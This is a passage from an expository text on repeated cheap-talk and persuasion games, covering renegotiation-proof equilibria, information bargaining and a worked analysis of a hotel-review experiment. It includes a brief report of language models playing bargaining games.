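As with short-run customers, the threat to ignore the seller forever after one lie can keep the seller fully honest. Each player earns 1/3 a round if the seller's δ is at least 3/4. The customer does not need to be patient, because in each round she does what is best for her in that round.

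She can also reward the seller for honesty. Suppose the seller always tells the truth and she buys everything he calls "high". When he says "low", she buys anyway with probability 1/4, determined by a public lottery. If either of them departs from this, they babble for ever. The seller sells all his good products and a quarter of the bad ones, so he averages 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 a round. The customer averages 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6.

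Buying a product that she knows is bad lowers her payoff by 1. Refusing it would lower her payoff by 1/6 in every later round. She therefore buys it if δ/(6(1 − δ)) is at least 1, which means that δ must be at least 6/7. The seller needs a δ of only 3/5, which is less than under plain honesty because he has more income to lose and sometimes sells a bad product without lying.

| Equilibrium | Seller's average payoff | Customer's average payoff | Lowest δ |
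|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0 | 0 | any |
| Honest seller, customer buys only good products | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Honest seller, customer also buys one bad product in four | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.86 |

The cap of 1/3 on the seller's payoff no longer holds, because he can now sell a bad product without lying about it. The customer knows the product is bad and accepts the loss in return for his honesty. If the lottery has her buy almost half of the bad products, he earns nearly 2/3, as much as with a binding rule, and she earns almost nothing. Kivinen and Kuzmics point out that the players can reach the same payoffs if the seller sometimes lies and the customer pretends to believe him.

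This arrangement fails if the seller cannot see what the customer does. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a treatment and never learns whether the patient followed the advice. A customer whose decisions were hidden would decline every bad product and lose nothing by it. The arrangement also fails if the players know which round is last, by the same backward induction as with short-run customers.

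Honest mistakes do less damage with a long-run customer. When a good product looks bad, she can refuse the next bad product she would otherwise have bought under the lottery, rather than stop listening to the seller, which would hurt them both. The seller loses 1 and she gains 1, so their total payoff is unchanged. Both must be able to see the evidence, because otherwise she could profit by inventing complaints.

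### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

Many other outcomes are possible. A *folk theorem* states that if players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that they can produce by some combination of actions, provided each player gets more than the other could hold them down to. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) traces the idea to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved the version for players who discount the future and see one another's moves. Kivinen and Kuzmics credit a 2021 paper by Meng with a folk theorem for repeated cheap talk.

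In the running example, the customer can hold the seller to 0 by declining everything, and the seller can hold the customer to 0 by telling her nothing. Their payoffs add up to at most 2/3 a round, all of it from good products. The possible average payoffs, with the seller's listed first, therefore fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 0). Any point inside the triangle is an equilibrium outcome for some δ below 1.

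This greatly weakens the theory's predictions. The theory is consistent with a patient seller and customer averaging 0.1 each, or with the seller averaging 0.6 and the customer 0.05. It rules out only payoffs outside the triangle, such as a long-run loss for the customer.

When a game has several equilibria, economists often pick the one that everybody prefers. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) does this for a single round of cheap talk between players with partly shared interests, where the equilibrium with the most messages is best for everyone. In the repeated game, the same rule excludes babbling, but it cannot choose between honesty at (1/3, 1/3) and paid honesty at (1/2, 1/6), because one player's gain is the other's loss along the whole edge of the triangle from (1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 0). The players must settle on the same point, and pairs in the laboratory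 do not always do so.

Some theorists accept the multiplicity of equilibria as a finding. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025), which models data brokers who bargain with producers, finds many equilibria and treats them as a feature of the market. Two markets with the same demand, costs and technology can then have quite different prices because of a bargaining convention, a platform's norms or one seller's reputation for sticking to a sequence of offers. This position is reasonable, but its predictions then depend on conventions that the model does not explain.

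*Relational communication* (Kolotilin and Li, 2021) adds voluntary payments to a repeated version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The sender can then back up a message by paying the receiver, and full honesty is possible even between impatient players. In the running example, the seller could pay the customer 1 whenever he said "high". This would cancel his profit on the sale, so he would have no reason to lie, and the customer could pay him in advance for the advice. In Kolotilin and Li's model, the players maximise their joint payoff in every efficient equilibrium, and an initial payment can divide the gains in any way that leaves each player at least their worst equilibrium payoff. So the model predicts how players communicate and decide, but not how they split the gains.

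### Would the players carry out the threat?

Another way to shrink the set of equilibria is to ask which threats the players would carry out. Ignoring a seller forever after one lie is an equilibrium, but once the punishment starts, both players get 0 a round when they could each get 1/3. They would both rather forget the lie and return to honesty, and the game already lets them communicate. If the seller expects the buyer to forgive him, the threat no longer deters him from lying.

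Kivinen and Kuzmics use a condition that Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed in 1989. An equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if both players never prefer the continuation it prescribes after one history to the one it prescribes after another. A punishment must therefore leave the punisher at least as well off as before. Otherwise both players would want to call it off.

This gives an exact limit for the running example. If the customer averages *w* a round in normal times, the seller averages at most 2/3 − *w*, because their combined average is at most 2/3. After a lie, the customer follows the seller's advice with probability *g* and otherwise declines whatever he says.

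1. If he tells the truth during the punishment, she earns *g*/3 a round. She has no wish to call it off if *g*/3 is at least *w*.
2. He could instead call every product "high" during the punishment and sell with probability *g*. The punishment hurts him only if *g* is less than his normal payoff, and so less than 2/3 − *w*.
3. Both conditions can hold only if 3*w* is less than 2/3 − *w*, which means that *w* must be below 1/6.

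Kivinen and Kuzmics show that no other kind of punishment does better. On the efficient edge of the triangle, the customer can therefore get anything between 0 and 1/6, and the seller gets the rest, between 1/2 and 2/3. The customer can approach 1/6 by buying slightly more than a quarter of the bad products. Full honesty, which would give each player 1/3, cannot be sustained in equilibrium, however patient the players are.

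The punishment at this limit has a *g* of about 1/2. For some time after a lie, the customer turns down half of the good products that the seller truthfully recommends, even though she would like to buy them. She still earns about as much as in normal times because she also stops buying bad products. The seller accepts this because telling the truth lets him return to normal trade.

The buyer also needs a deterrent, since she might refuse a bad product when she is supposed to buy one. If she does, the seller calls every product "high" for a while and she buys them all, so he earns 1 a round and she loses 1/3. She keeps buying because refusing would restart the penalty, and he has no reason to end it early.

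The customer's limit depends on the share *p* of products that are good. For *p* up to 1/2, the same steps give a limit of 2*p*²/(1 + *p*) a round, while full honesty would give her *p*. If one product in ten is good, she can get less than 0.02 a round out of a possible 0.1. An honest seller with few good products earns little, so she has to give him more, relative to her own gains, to make him value the relationship.

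Kivinen and Kuzmics prove a general version for any repeated cheap-talk game where the receiver has a different best action in each state and the sender sometimes prefers another action. In these games, every weakly renegotiation-proof payoff falls short of the receiver's best by at least a fixed amount, whatever the discount factor. The first condition matters because, if the customer could file a complaint that got the seller fined without hurting herself, she could punish him and get full honesty without giving up any payoff.

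The receiver does not always end up with the smaller share. In an efficient renegotiation-proof equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game with bias *b*, the receiver adds at most *b*/2 to the true state. A larger bias lowers her highest possible payoff, but even as the bias grows without limit, she can still keep about four-fifths of what information is worth to her.

These results narrow the set but don't give a single prediction. Babbling in every round still passes the test, because it never prescribes anything better that the players could return to. Kivinen and Kuzmics acknowledge that one can criticise the condition as too weak, but some games have no equilibrium that meets a stronger condition from Farrell and Maskin. Kivinen and Kuzmics also assume at first that each player sees the other's whole strategy, including the odds of any private lottery. If players see only the state, the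 message and the decision, the upper limit on the receiver's payoff still holds, but the claim that the seller and customer can get close to it needs a looser condition, under which players renegotiate only if both gain more than some small amount.

### Persuasion as a bargain

In *Information Bargaining*, Yue Lin and colleagues treat the choice among these outcomes as a negotiation. Before any trade, the players agree on binding rules for the sender's messages and the receiver's responses. If they fail to agree, they babble, an outcome either player can cause alone.

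Suppose the customer follows the seller's advice, and he recommends all good products and a share *x* of the bad ones. He earns (1 + 2*x*)/3 a round and she earns (1 − 2*x*)/3, the payoffs Lin and colleagues use in some of their tests. In the usual commitment model the seller proposes first, so he sets *x* at 1/2 and she earns nothing. Lin and colleagues separate his two advantages, knowing the state and proposing first. If the customer proposed first, she could refuse to listen unless *x* was 0.

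Bargaining theory offers several ways to split the gains when neither side has the first move. John Nash's solution maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. That product is (1 − 4*x*²)/9, which is largest at *x* = 0, so the seller is honest and each player gets 1/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most they could get (2/3 for the seller and 1/3 for the customer). The seller then gets 4/9 and the customer 2/9, and the seller recommends one in six bad products.

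Both solutions give the customer more than the 1/6 that renegotiation allows. The results differ because a bargaining solution assumes that the agreement is binding, while renegotiation-proofness requires that the players be willing to enforce it themselves. Lin and colleagues accept that repetition does not give anyone the power to commit first, and that in practice someone must provide a commitment device.

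The experiments tested the idea on language models rather than people. Of five models, two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did well enough on problems with known answers to be tested on long-term persuasion. With o3 in the basic version, a player who always made the proposals got 0.66 out of a possible 2/3. When the players took turns proposing, the one who made the final proposal averaged 0.49, against 0.40 in a matching bargaining game. An equal split would have been 0.33, so taking turns made the outcome fairer but not equal. Each result comes from 12 runs in which the prompt told the models to be rational and self-interested, so the results provide little evidence about how people would bargain.

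### Many rounds of talk about one fixed state

Repetition works differently when the players talk for many rounds about a single state and the receiver decides only once, at the end. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message can, even if only one side has information. *Long Persuasion Games* (Forges and Koessler, 2006) gives an example with evidence, where an expert can prove which of two equally likely states is true. In one round, his equilibrium payoff is at most 2. In the longer conversation, he first gives a hint that is right three times in four. After one hint, the decision-maker takes an action worth 3 to the expert in either state. After the other, the two toss a coin that neither can rig, and the expert shows his proof only if it lands tails. His payoff then averages 3 in both states, so he has no reason to prefer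 either hint. The expert's payoffs in this example depend on the state. A seller who wants the sale whatever the state gains nothing from a longer conversation, as *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) notes, citing Lipnowski and Ravid. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) explains why in a related game. Every type of sender steers towards whichever conversation makes the receiver most cooperative, and extra rounds only add more conversations to choose from.

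## A worked case: ten hotels with seven reviews each

In *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games*, Apel, Erev and colleagues (2022) built a ten-round game from real hotel reviews and then looked for an equilibrium of a simplified version. The sender can only choose which guest's review to pass on, so his messages are evidence, whereas most of the senders discussed so far could say whatever they liked about a state with two values.

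### The rules

The sender plays a travel agent, whom Apel and colleagues call the expert, and the receiver plays a traveller. The same two people play ten rounds together, each with a different hotel.

1. The expert sees seven reviews by past guests of the hotel, with the score that each guest gave. Scores run from 2.5 to 10.
2. He sends the traveller one of the reviews.
3. The traveller reads the text without its score, and either takes the hotel or stays at home.
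4. The computer draws one of the hotel's seven scores at random.
5. If she took the hotel, she earns the drawn score minus 8 and the expert earns 1. If she stayed at home, both earn 0.
6. Both players see her decision, the drawn score and the payoffs.

The state is the hotel's set of seven scores. Taking the hotel has a positive expected payoff when those scores average more than 8, so the acceptance threshold is an expected score of 8.

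A player's chance of winning a one-dollar bonus equals the share of available points that he or she earned, so each sale raises the expert's chance by ten percentage points. A player who wants the bonus should therefore maximise expected points, however much he or she dislikes risk.

The reviews come from Booking.com. Apel and colleagues picked ten hotels at random, and seven reviews of each. The last column of the table shows what the traveller gains on average by taking the hotel.

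| Hotel | Scores | Average | Average minus 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5, 3.3, 3.3, 3.8, 4.2, 5.8, 6.3 | 4.17 | −3.83 |
| 2 | 3.3, 3.3, 6.3, 7.9, 8.3, 8.3, 9.2 | 6.66 | −1.34 |
| 3 | 5, 5.8, 7.1, 7.5, 8.3, 8.8, 9.6 | 7.44 | −0.56 |
| 4 | 5.4, 5.8, 7.1, 8.3, 9.2, 10, 10 | 7.97 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 5.8, 6.3, 7.5, 8.8, 8.8, 9.6, 10 | 8.11 | +0.11 |
| 6 | 5.4, 7.1, 7.5, 8.3, 10, 10, 10 | 8.33 | +0.33 |
| 7 | 6.3, 8.3, 8.8, 9.2, 10, 10, 10 | 8.94 | +0.94 |
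| 8 | 7.9, 8.8, 9.2, 9.2, 9.6, 9.6, 10 | 9.19 | +1.19 |
| 9 | 9.2, 9.2, 9.6, 9.6, 9.6, 9.6, 10 | 9.54 | +1.54 |
| 10 | 9.6, 9.6, 9.6, 9.6, 10, 10, 10 | 9.77 | +1.77 |

A traveller who took every hotel would gain about 0.1 points over the ten rounds. Apel and colleagues set the cost at 8 to bring this figure close to zero. A traveller who knew the averages would take hotels 5 to 10 and gain 5.88 points.

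### Why the ten-round game resists a solution

Neither player has the prior that Bayes' rule requires. The expert does not know which hotels will come up later. The traveller learns from the instructions that scores lie between 2.5 and 10 and that the expert earns a point whenever she takes a hotel. About his knowledge, she learns only that he "will have some information", not that he is choosing among seven reviews. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2023) describes a later version of the game in which a hotel counts as good if its rating is at least 8.0, and only the expert knows this definition.

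*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models better-informed players. The sender also picks one true item from several, but the players share a prior, and the receiver knows how many items the sender had and how such items are distributed around the truth. She can therefore estimate how flattering a hand-picked item is likely to be.

Theorists can still analyse a game without a prior. In a *pre-Bayesian game*, each player has private information, but nobody puts probabilities on it. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) defines an *ex-post equilibrium* for such games, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' whatever the private information turns out to be. Some games have no such equilibrium, even if players may randomise.

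The ten hotels have no such equilibrium either, even in a single round where the traveller sees the review's score. She would have to accept hotel 10 and refuse hotels 3 and 4. But every review of hotel 10 scores either 9.6 or 10. If she accepts when she sees a 9.6, the expert can get her to accept hotel 3 by showing her a 9.6 review of it. If she accepts when she sees a 10, he can get her to accept hotel 4 by showing her a review of it that scores 10.

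Playing ten rounds creates a history, and a strategy may respond to every detail of it. By the last round the traveller has read nine reviews and seen nine drawn scores. From these she could learn how good hotels tend to be, how the expert chooses reviews, and how guests' words relate to their scores, but she has little evidence about any of them. Hotels 4 and 5, for example, have average scores on opposite sides of 8, yet each gives her a gain in four draws out of seven. She also never sees the score of the review she read, so she cannot tell whether the expert picked the most flattering one.

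Guests have no agreed way of turning words into scores. One called hotel 8 "great" and "spotless", complained that the double bed was two singles, and gave the hotel 7.9. Another found the room very small and scored the hotel 9.2. A traveller who read only the texts could easily have ranked the two reviews in the opposite order.

### A simpler game

Apel and colleagues know of no result showing that a game of this kind, with many stages and no prior, has an equilibrium, so they analyse a simpler game that differs from the real one in four ways.

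- *The players deal with all ten hotels at once.* The expert chooses a message for every hotel and the traveller chooses a response to every message before either sees a result. This removes the order of the hotels, the last round and any learning along the way.
- *Strategies ignore history.* The traveller responds to a given message in the same way whatever happened before. This removes reputation, punishment and reward.
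- *Numbers replace texts.* The expert sends a score, such as 9.2, and the traveller reads it as 9.2. This removes the problem of what words mean.
- *Average scores replace drawn scores as payoffs.* This removes luck.

The last change does little harm, because the bonus gives the players reason to care only about expected points. Ignoring history is a much larger change, because it removes nearly everything that distinguishes a repeated game from a single round.

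The calculations also assume a prior that the real players lacked. To judge whether a 9.2 is worth accepting, the traveller must know the list of hotels and the expert's rule for choosing scores, so that she can work out which hotels he presents with a 9.2 and what they average. In effect, the simpler game is a single round in which each hotel comes up with probability 1/10.

Apel and colleagues formally let the expert send any number in an interval, which they interpret as 0 to 10, but their proof allows only scores that the hotel's guests gave. Without that limit, he could send a 9.2 for hotel 1 as well, and the game would be cheap talk.

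### The full pooling equilibrium

Apel and colleagues sort the hotels into groups that share a score, so that as many hotels as possible are in a group averaging above 8. They group the ten hotels in the table as follows.

| Score the expert sends | Hotels | Their average | Traveller's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 3, 5, 10 | 8.44 | takes the hotel |
| 9.2 | 2, 4, 7, 8, 9 | 8.46 | takes the hotel |
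| 8.3 | 6 | 8.33 | takes the hotel |
| 6.3 | 1 | 4.17 | stays at home |

The traveller's strategy is to accept any score above 8. This is called the *full pooling equilibrium* because the expert shows a score above 8 for every hotel that has one, and the traveller accepts all of these hotels.

If the traveller sees a 9.6, she knows the hotel is one of three that average 8.44, so she gains on average by accepting. The same goes for a 9.2 and an 8.3. If she sees a 6.3, she knows it is hotel 1, where she would lose 3.83 points on average, so she stays at home. With the expert's rule fixed, no other strategy earns her more.

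If the traveller's strategy stays fixed, the expert sells every hotel with a score above 8. He therefore sells nine hotels, all except hotel 1, whose highest score is 6.3. The traveller gains 3.95 points in total.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires the traveller to have a belief about the hotel after any score that the expert never sends. After a 10, she could believe that it is hotel 10 and accept, and after a 7.9 she could believe that it is hotel 2 and refuse. Because the expert must send a real guest's score, she can attribute a 10 only to a hotel where some guest gave a 10, whereas cheap talk would not limit her beliefs in this way.

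No equilibrium sells hotel 1. To be sold, it would have to share a score with hotels far enough above 8 to make up its shortfall of 3.83. The only hotels above 8 that share a score with it are hotel 5 (6.3 and 5.8) and hotel 7 (6.3), and their combined excess over 8 is only 1.05. Apel and colleagues reach the same conclusion by checking the combinations one at a time. They leave out the 3.3 that hotel 1 shares with hotel 2, but hotel 2 is also below 8, so it cannot make up any of the shortfall.

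The weak hotels sell only because the expert doesn't send the best reviews of the strong ones. Hotels 7, 8 and 9 all have a 10, but he sends a 9.2 for each, so the traveller has reason to accept a 9.2 even though it could come from hotel 2. If he always sent the highest score, a 9.2 would come only from hotel 2 and a 9.6 only from hotel 3, and the traveller should refuse both. So in this case it matters which score above 8 he sends, although he sells nine hotels either way as long as she goes on accepting.

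This depends on the particular hotels. Apel and colleagues used a second list of ten to test their predictive models, and with that list the expert can send the best score every time and still sell nine hotels. Eight of the nine have a best score of 10 and together average 8.49. The ninth has a best score of 9.6 and averages 8.04 on its own. The two lists have very similar averages, so the difference comes from which scores the hotels happen to share.

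### Other equilibria of the same game

Suppose the traveller accepts only a 10. The expert then sends a 10 for each of the seven hotels that have one, hotels 4 to 10. These hotels average 8.84, so she is right to accept. For hotels 1, 2 and 3 he might as well send each one's best score. Those scores then come only from hotels that average below 8, so she is right to refuse. This is also an equilibrium. The expert sells seven hotels instead of nine, and the traveller gains 5.85 points, almost as much as she would gain by knowing every hotel's average.

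No other rule for accepting scores would give her a higher payoff. She wants hotel 10, so she must accept either a 9.6, which means also accepting hotel 3, or a 10, which means also accepting hotel 4. Accepting hotel 4 lowers her payoff by only 0.03.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, prove a general result about such rules. Their speaker makes one true statement from a set that depends on the state, and the listener accepts or rejects, as in the simplified hotel game. They look for the rule that minimises the listener's mistakes if she can commit to it in advance. With finitely many states, she never needs to randomise, and every best rule is part of an equilibrium, so she would be willing to follow it without commitment. The result also holds when some mistakes are worse than others, as they are with hotels.

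Their best rules tend to be stricter than the literal meaning of the evidence. In one of their examples, a speaker wants to show that his average rank on two tasks is in the top half, but he can reveal only one rank. A listener who accepts any rank above the middle is wrong a quarter of the time, while one who insists on a rank in the top third is wrong a sixth of the time. The traveller who needs only an average of 8 but insists on a 10 is likewise allowing for a speaker who picks his own evidence.

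In one of the stranger equilibria, the traveller accepts only a 9.6 and refuses even a 10. The expert sells hotels 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10 by sending a 9.6. He cannot sell the rest whatever he sends, so he can send a 10 for hotel 4, an 8.3 for hotels 2 and 6, and a 6.3 for hotels 1 and 7. A 10 then identifies hotel 4, which averages 7.97, so refusing it is a best response. The hotels behind an 8.3 average 7.49 and those behind a 6.3 average 6.56, so she refuses these as well.

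| Scores the traveller accepts | Hotels the expert sells | Traveller's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| any above 8 | nine (all but 1) | 3.95 |
| 9.2 and 10 | eight (all but 1 and 3) | 4.51 |
| 9.6 and 10 | eight (all but 1 and 2) | 5.29 |
| 10 only | seven (4 to 10) | 5.85 |
| 9.6 only | five (3, 5, 8, 9, 10) | 4.05 |

The table omits some equilibria but includes the extremes. In every equilibrium, the expert sells between five and nine hotels, and the traveller gains between 3.95 and 5.85. So the full pooling equilibrium is the best for the expert and the worst for the traveller.

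### Which equilibrium is the prediction?

In every equilibrium, hotels 5, 8, 9 and 10 sell and hotel 1 does not. Hotel 10, for example, always sells because it has only 9.6s and 10s, and the only weak hotels with those scores are hotels 3 and 4, which fall short of 8 by too little to bring hotel 10 below the threshold. Whether hotels 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 sell depends on which equilibrium the players are in.

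Several theorists have proposed ways to choose among equilibria. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, object to equilibria that rest on a lopsided reading of messages. In one example, an incumbent politician knows which of two challengers would suit the times, and can reveal this or keep quiet. He prefers to keep quiet in both cases, and a voter who learned nothing would re-elect him. Yet in some equilibria he always loses, because the voter treats silence as strong evidence for one challenger. Their test discards an equilibrium if a group of sender types could switch to a different message that would benefit all of them once the receiver understood it, and that no other type both could and would want to send.

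The equilibrium in which the traveller refuses a 10 fails this test. The expert could announce that a 10 now means hotel 4, 6 or 7, none of which he can sell in that equilibrium. They average 8.41, so a traveller who understood him would accept. The same argument rules out every equilibrium with fewer than seven sales. It does not help choose between full pooling and the equilibrium where she accepts only a 10. In the latter, the unsold hotels are 1, 2 and 3, which are all below 8, so no announcement about them could persuade her.

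Another proposal assumes that a sender with nothing to gain from concealment tells the truth. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, shows that this can leave no equilibrium when the receiver only approves or rejects. An aircraft maker has a design that is equally likely to be good or bad, and two bad designs in three produce evidence of a fault. The regulator approves only if the design is good with probability at least 2/3. In every equilibrium she rejects, and the maker hides evidence of a fault at least a quarter of the time when he has it. But he gains nothing by hiding it if she always rejects, so the assumption requires him to disclose it. If he always disclosed it, a design with no reported fault would be good with probability 3/4. She would then approve such designs, which would give him a reason to hide the evidence again.

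Jiang's remedy is to add a little uncertainty about the receiver's payoff, so that a more convincing message is always slightly better for the sender. In the hotel case, the traveller becomes a little more likely to accept a score when the hotels that get it are better on average. The equilibrium in which she accepts only a 10 is consistent with this, because the hotels that get a 10 are the best on average. Full pooling, in which the expert never sends a 10, remains an equilibrium only if she would take a 10 as a worse sign than an 8.3. Otherwise he would switch to a 10 for hotel 6. Taking a perfect score as the worse sign would be odd, so full pooling is a less plausible forecast, at least among players who see the numbers.

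Apel and colleagues selected full pooling as the equilibrium that maximises the number of sales. Their claim that people follow the equilibrium more closely when they exchange texts than when they exchange bare scores therefore applies only to that equilibrium. A traveller who refuses a 9.2 departs from full pooling, but she may be following another equilibrium, so her refusal alone does not show that she is irrational. Travellers' responses to scores between 8 and 10 would distinguish the equilibria. Responses to a 6.3 would not, because a traveller who takes any score above 8 and one who insists on a 10 both refuse it.

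Having several equilibria also means that trust need not unravel backwards from a known last round, because the expert's chance of a sale in that round could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. If the players drew a hotel afresh from a known list in each round, the traveller could reward good behaviour with full pooling at the end and punish bad behaviour by accepting only a 9.6. Over the last three rounds, the expert would expect 1.2 more sales under the reward than under the punishment, which is more than he could gain from one improper sale. So history could matter in equilibrium even in a ten-round game, and the simplified game leaves this out by construction.

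### What evidence forces into the open

If the expert could send any number, he could send the same one for every hotel. The ten hotels average 8.01, so the traveller would accept them all and gain about 0.1 in total. Every other cheap-talk equilibrium would have the same payoffs. If he must show a real review, he loses at least the sale of hotel 1, and her gain rises to at least 3.95.

Evidence can also help the seller. If a hotel cost 8.1 instead of 8, a traveller who learned nothing would refuse every hotel, and the seller would sell none under cheap talk. He would still sell nine in the full pooling equilibrium, because the groups of hotels for which he shows an 8.3, a 9.2 and a 9.6 all average more than 8.1.

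The classic result on evidence is stronger than this. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a seller who can prove his product's quality ends up revealing it fully (recounted in Titova and Zhang, 2025, *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*). Suppose the traveller chose how many nights to book, and booked more the better she thought the hotel was. If the expert could prove any true fact, he would prove that the best hotel was the best. Without that proof, the traveller would rule out the best hotel, so the expert would then want to prove that the second-best was second-best, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this *unravelling*.

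The argument needs a receiver who can always respond a little more favourably, but the traveller can only accept or refuse. Once a hotel sells, the expert gains nothing by distinguishing it from a slightly worse one. Titova and Zhang point out that good senders may then be content to share a message with weaker ones, which is why hotels 7, 8 and 9 share theirs with hotel 2 in the full pooling equilibrium.

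The expert's evidence is also much more limited than their sender's. Their sender can make any true statement, including one that proves the state, so in every equilibrium he earns at least as much as he would if the receiver knew the state. With evidence like that, the expert would be sure of selling hotels 5 to 10, but with one review he isn't, so hotels 6 and 7 can go unsold when the traveller accepts only a 9.6.

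But a sender who can make any true statement can also be vague. Titova and Zhang's sender could tell the traveller only that the hotel is one of the ten on the list. That is true of hotel 1 too, and the traveller would accept because the ten average 8.01. So with richer evidence there is an equilibrium in which the expert sells all ten hotels and the traveller gains almost nothing. This cannot happen when he must show one of the hotel's own reviews, because hotel 1 has no good review and goes unsold. If the rules let him stay silent, he could say nothing about any hotel and sell them all.

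More reviews to choose from would not necessarily help the traveller either. Haghtalab and colleagues summarise a result of Milgrom's in which a seller who can reveal only a fixed number of facts always picks the most favourable ones. In their own model, a sender with many anecdotes sends almost the most extreme one, although he very probably has another close to the truth. The receiver allows for the bias but loses precision, and for some distributions she does better with a sender who has only a few anecdotes and shares her preferences. With seven reviews each, seven of the ten hotels already have a 10. With seventy each, even hotel 2 might have one, and a traveller who accepted only a 10 would then accept nearly every hotel.

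## How people played the hotel game and a later buyer-seller game

In the full pooling equilibrium of the simplified hotel game, the expert sells nine out of ten hotels. Apel and colleagues also had people play the real ten-round game, in which experts who sent texts sold 7.18 hotels on average. Apel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that players who exchange texts follow this equilibrium and players who exchange bare scores do not.

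### The players and their pay

They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each player earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, plus a chance at the one-dollar bonus. Software paired the players and assigned their roles at random.

Of 3,548 recruits, about a third failed to type a code word hidden in the instructions, and many others left or lost a partner who had failed or left. Apel and colleagues also dropped the 16 per cent of travellers who failed or skipped a test after the last round, which asked them to pick out the two reviews they had read from a list of four. That left 408 pairs, or 23 per cent of the recruits. Another 101 pairs played with the second list of hotels.

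These exclusions probably make play look more careful than it would be among everyone who signed up. The rule for slow players was much looser. Apel and colleagues removed a pair for lateness only if a player missed more than 90 per cent of the deadlines, which means all ten in a ten-round game. According to the instructions, the computer chose at random for a late traveller and sent the lowest-scoring review for a late expert. The computer may therefore have made some recorded choices.

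The bonus also gave the expert a stronger reason to think hard than the traveller. A sale was worth 10 cents on average to the expert. The traveller started with 18.2 points and could reach at most 35, by taking every hotel except hotel 1 and drawing the best score each time. If her chance of the bonus was her total divided by 35, one point was worth about 3 cents. Her payoffs in the full pooling equilibrium and the one where she insists on a 10 differ by only 1.9 points, or about 5 cents.

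### Seven hotels instead of nine

The median traveller took seven hotels, and 95 per cent took at least five. A traveller who knew every hotel's average score would have taken six. Raifer, Rotman and colleagues (2021) reused the data to build an automatic expert in *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games*, and report an average of 7.36 for the human experts. Both 7.18 and 7.36 are well short of nine. Even if nobody ever took hotel 1, an average of 7.18 means that travellers took the other nine hotels only 80 per cent of the time.

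Apel and colleagues compare this with *probability matching*, which means choosing an option about as often as it turns out well, instead of always choosing the better option. In the hotel game, the drawn score is above 8 in 44 of the 70 possible cases, or 63 per cent, and seven of the ten hotels have average scores above or very close to 8. A traveller who matched probabilities could therefore choose about seven hotels without ever thinking about the expert's motives.

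The number of hotels each traveller took had a standard deviation of 1.52, close to the 1.42 expected if every traveller had taken each hotel with the same 72 per cent chance. Some travellers may have trusted every good review while others insisted on a glowing one, but the totals alone also give little sign of such groups.

Travellers responded to what they read. They took a hotel more often when the reviewer had given it a higher score, although they never saw that score. They also took hotels 25 per cent more often when the positive part of the review ended with a summary such as "We would stay there again". Guests who write such sentences probably also give higher scores, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

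Experts exaggerated more as the ten rounds went on, and travellers became slightly less likely to accept. Apel and colleagues treat the score closest to a hotel's average as the honest one, and measure exaggeration as the fraction of the distance from that score to the hotel's best score that the expert went. For hotel 2, the honest score is 6.3 and the best is 9.2, so an expert who sent the review with an 8.3 exaggerated by 2/2.9, or 69 per cent. Exaggeration was also greater for hotels that left more room for it. Each pair met the hotels in a random order, so neither change over the rounds comes from the hotels themselves.

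Rising exaggeration fits the theory of reputation, because an expert has less reason to protect a reputation as a known last round approaches. It also fits an expert who is learning that flattering reviews persuade travellers. Apel and colleagues also offer two possible explanations for the travellers' behaviour. The travellers may have learned to read the reviews better, or they may have lost trust in the expert.

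In a later version of the game, players improved with practice. In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, 245 people played on a phone app against automatic experts that followed simple fixed rules, such as always sending the best review. Players scored a point for every right decision, including refusing a bad hotel, and had to reach a target of 8 to 10 points against one expert before meeting the next. Beating all six experts took at least 60 decisions, but the median player made 280. The data include only people who beat all six, so anyone who failed to learn and gave up is missing. A fixed rule is also easier to learn than the habits of a human partner over ten rounds.

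In the original experiment, travellers' choices also depended on the previous round. A traveller who had taken the last hotel was more likely to take the next one. Travellers were also less likely to accept after a high drawn score than after a low one, and Apel and colleagues think those who had just lost points were trying to win them back. Strategies in the simplified game ignore history, so they cannot produce such patterns.

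Part of the dependence on history may arise without any reaction to past events. A person who accepts readily will tend to accept in both of two successive rounds. The players also met each hotel only once, so a high drawn score is followed, on average, by a slightly worse hotel with slightly worse reviews. The remaining nine hotels average 7.82 after hotel 10 and 8.44 after hotel 1. A careful test of whether history matters would have to allow for both effects.

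### Texts against bare scores

To test whether language matters, Apel and colleagues had 60 more pairs play without any text. These experts saw only the seven scores and sent the traveller one of them. For both groups, full pooling predicts that the expert sends a score above 8 whenever he can and that the traveller accepts the hotel only after seeing such a score.

Hotels 2 and 3 are the best test of the experts' behaviour, because their average scores are clearly below 8 but each has some scores above 8. Experts who sent texts chose a review with a score above 8 for these hotels more often than experts who sent bare scores. The equilibrium predicts that travellers refuse hotels with scores below 8, but travellers who saw bare scores took them more often than those who read texts. The difference between the groups was significant for scores below 8 (p = 0.007) and above 8 (p = 0.027).

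Two further conditions complicate the story. Apel and colleagues mention them only in footnotes.

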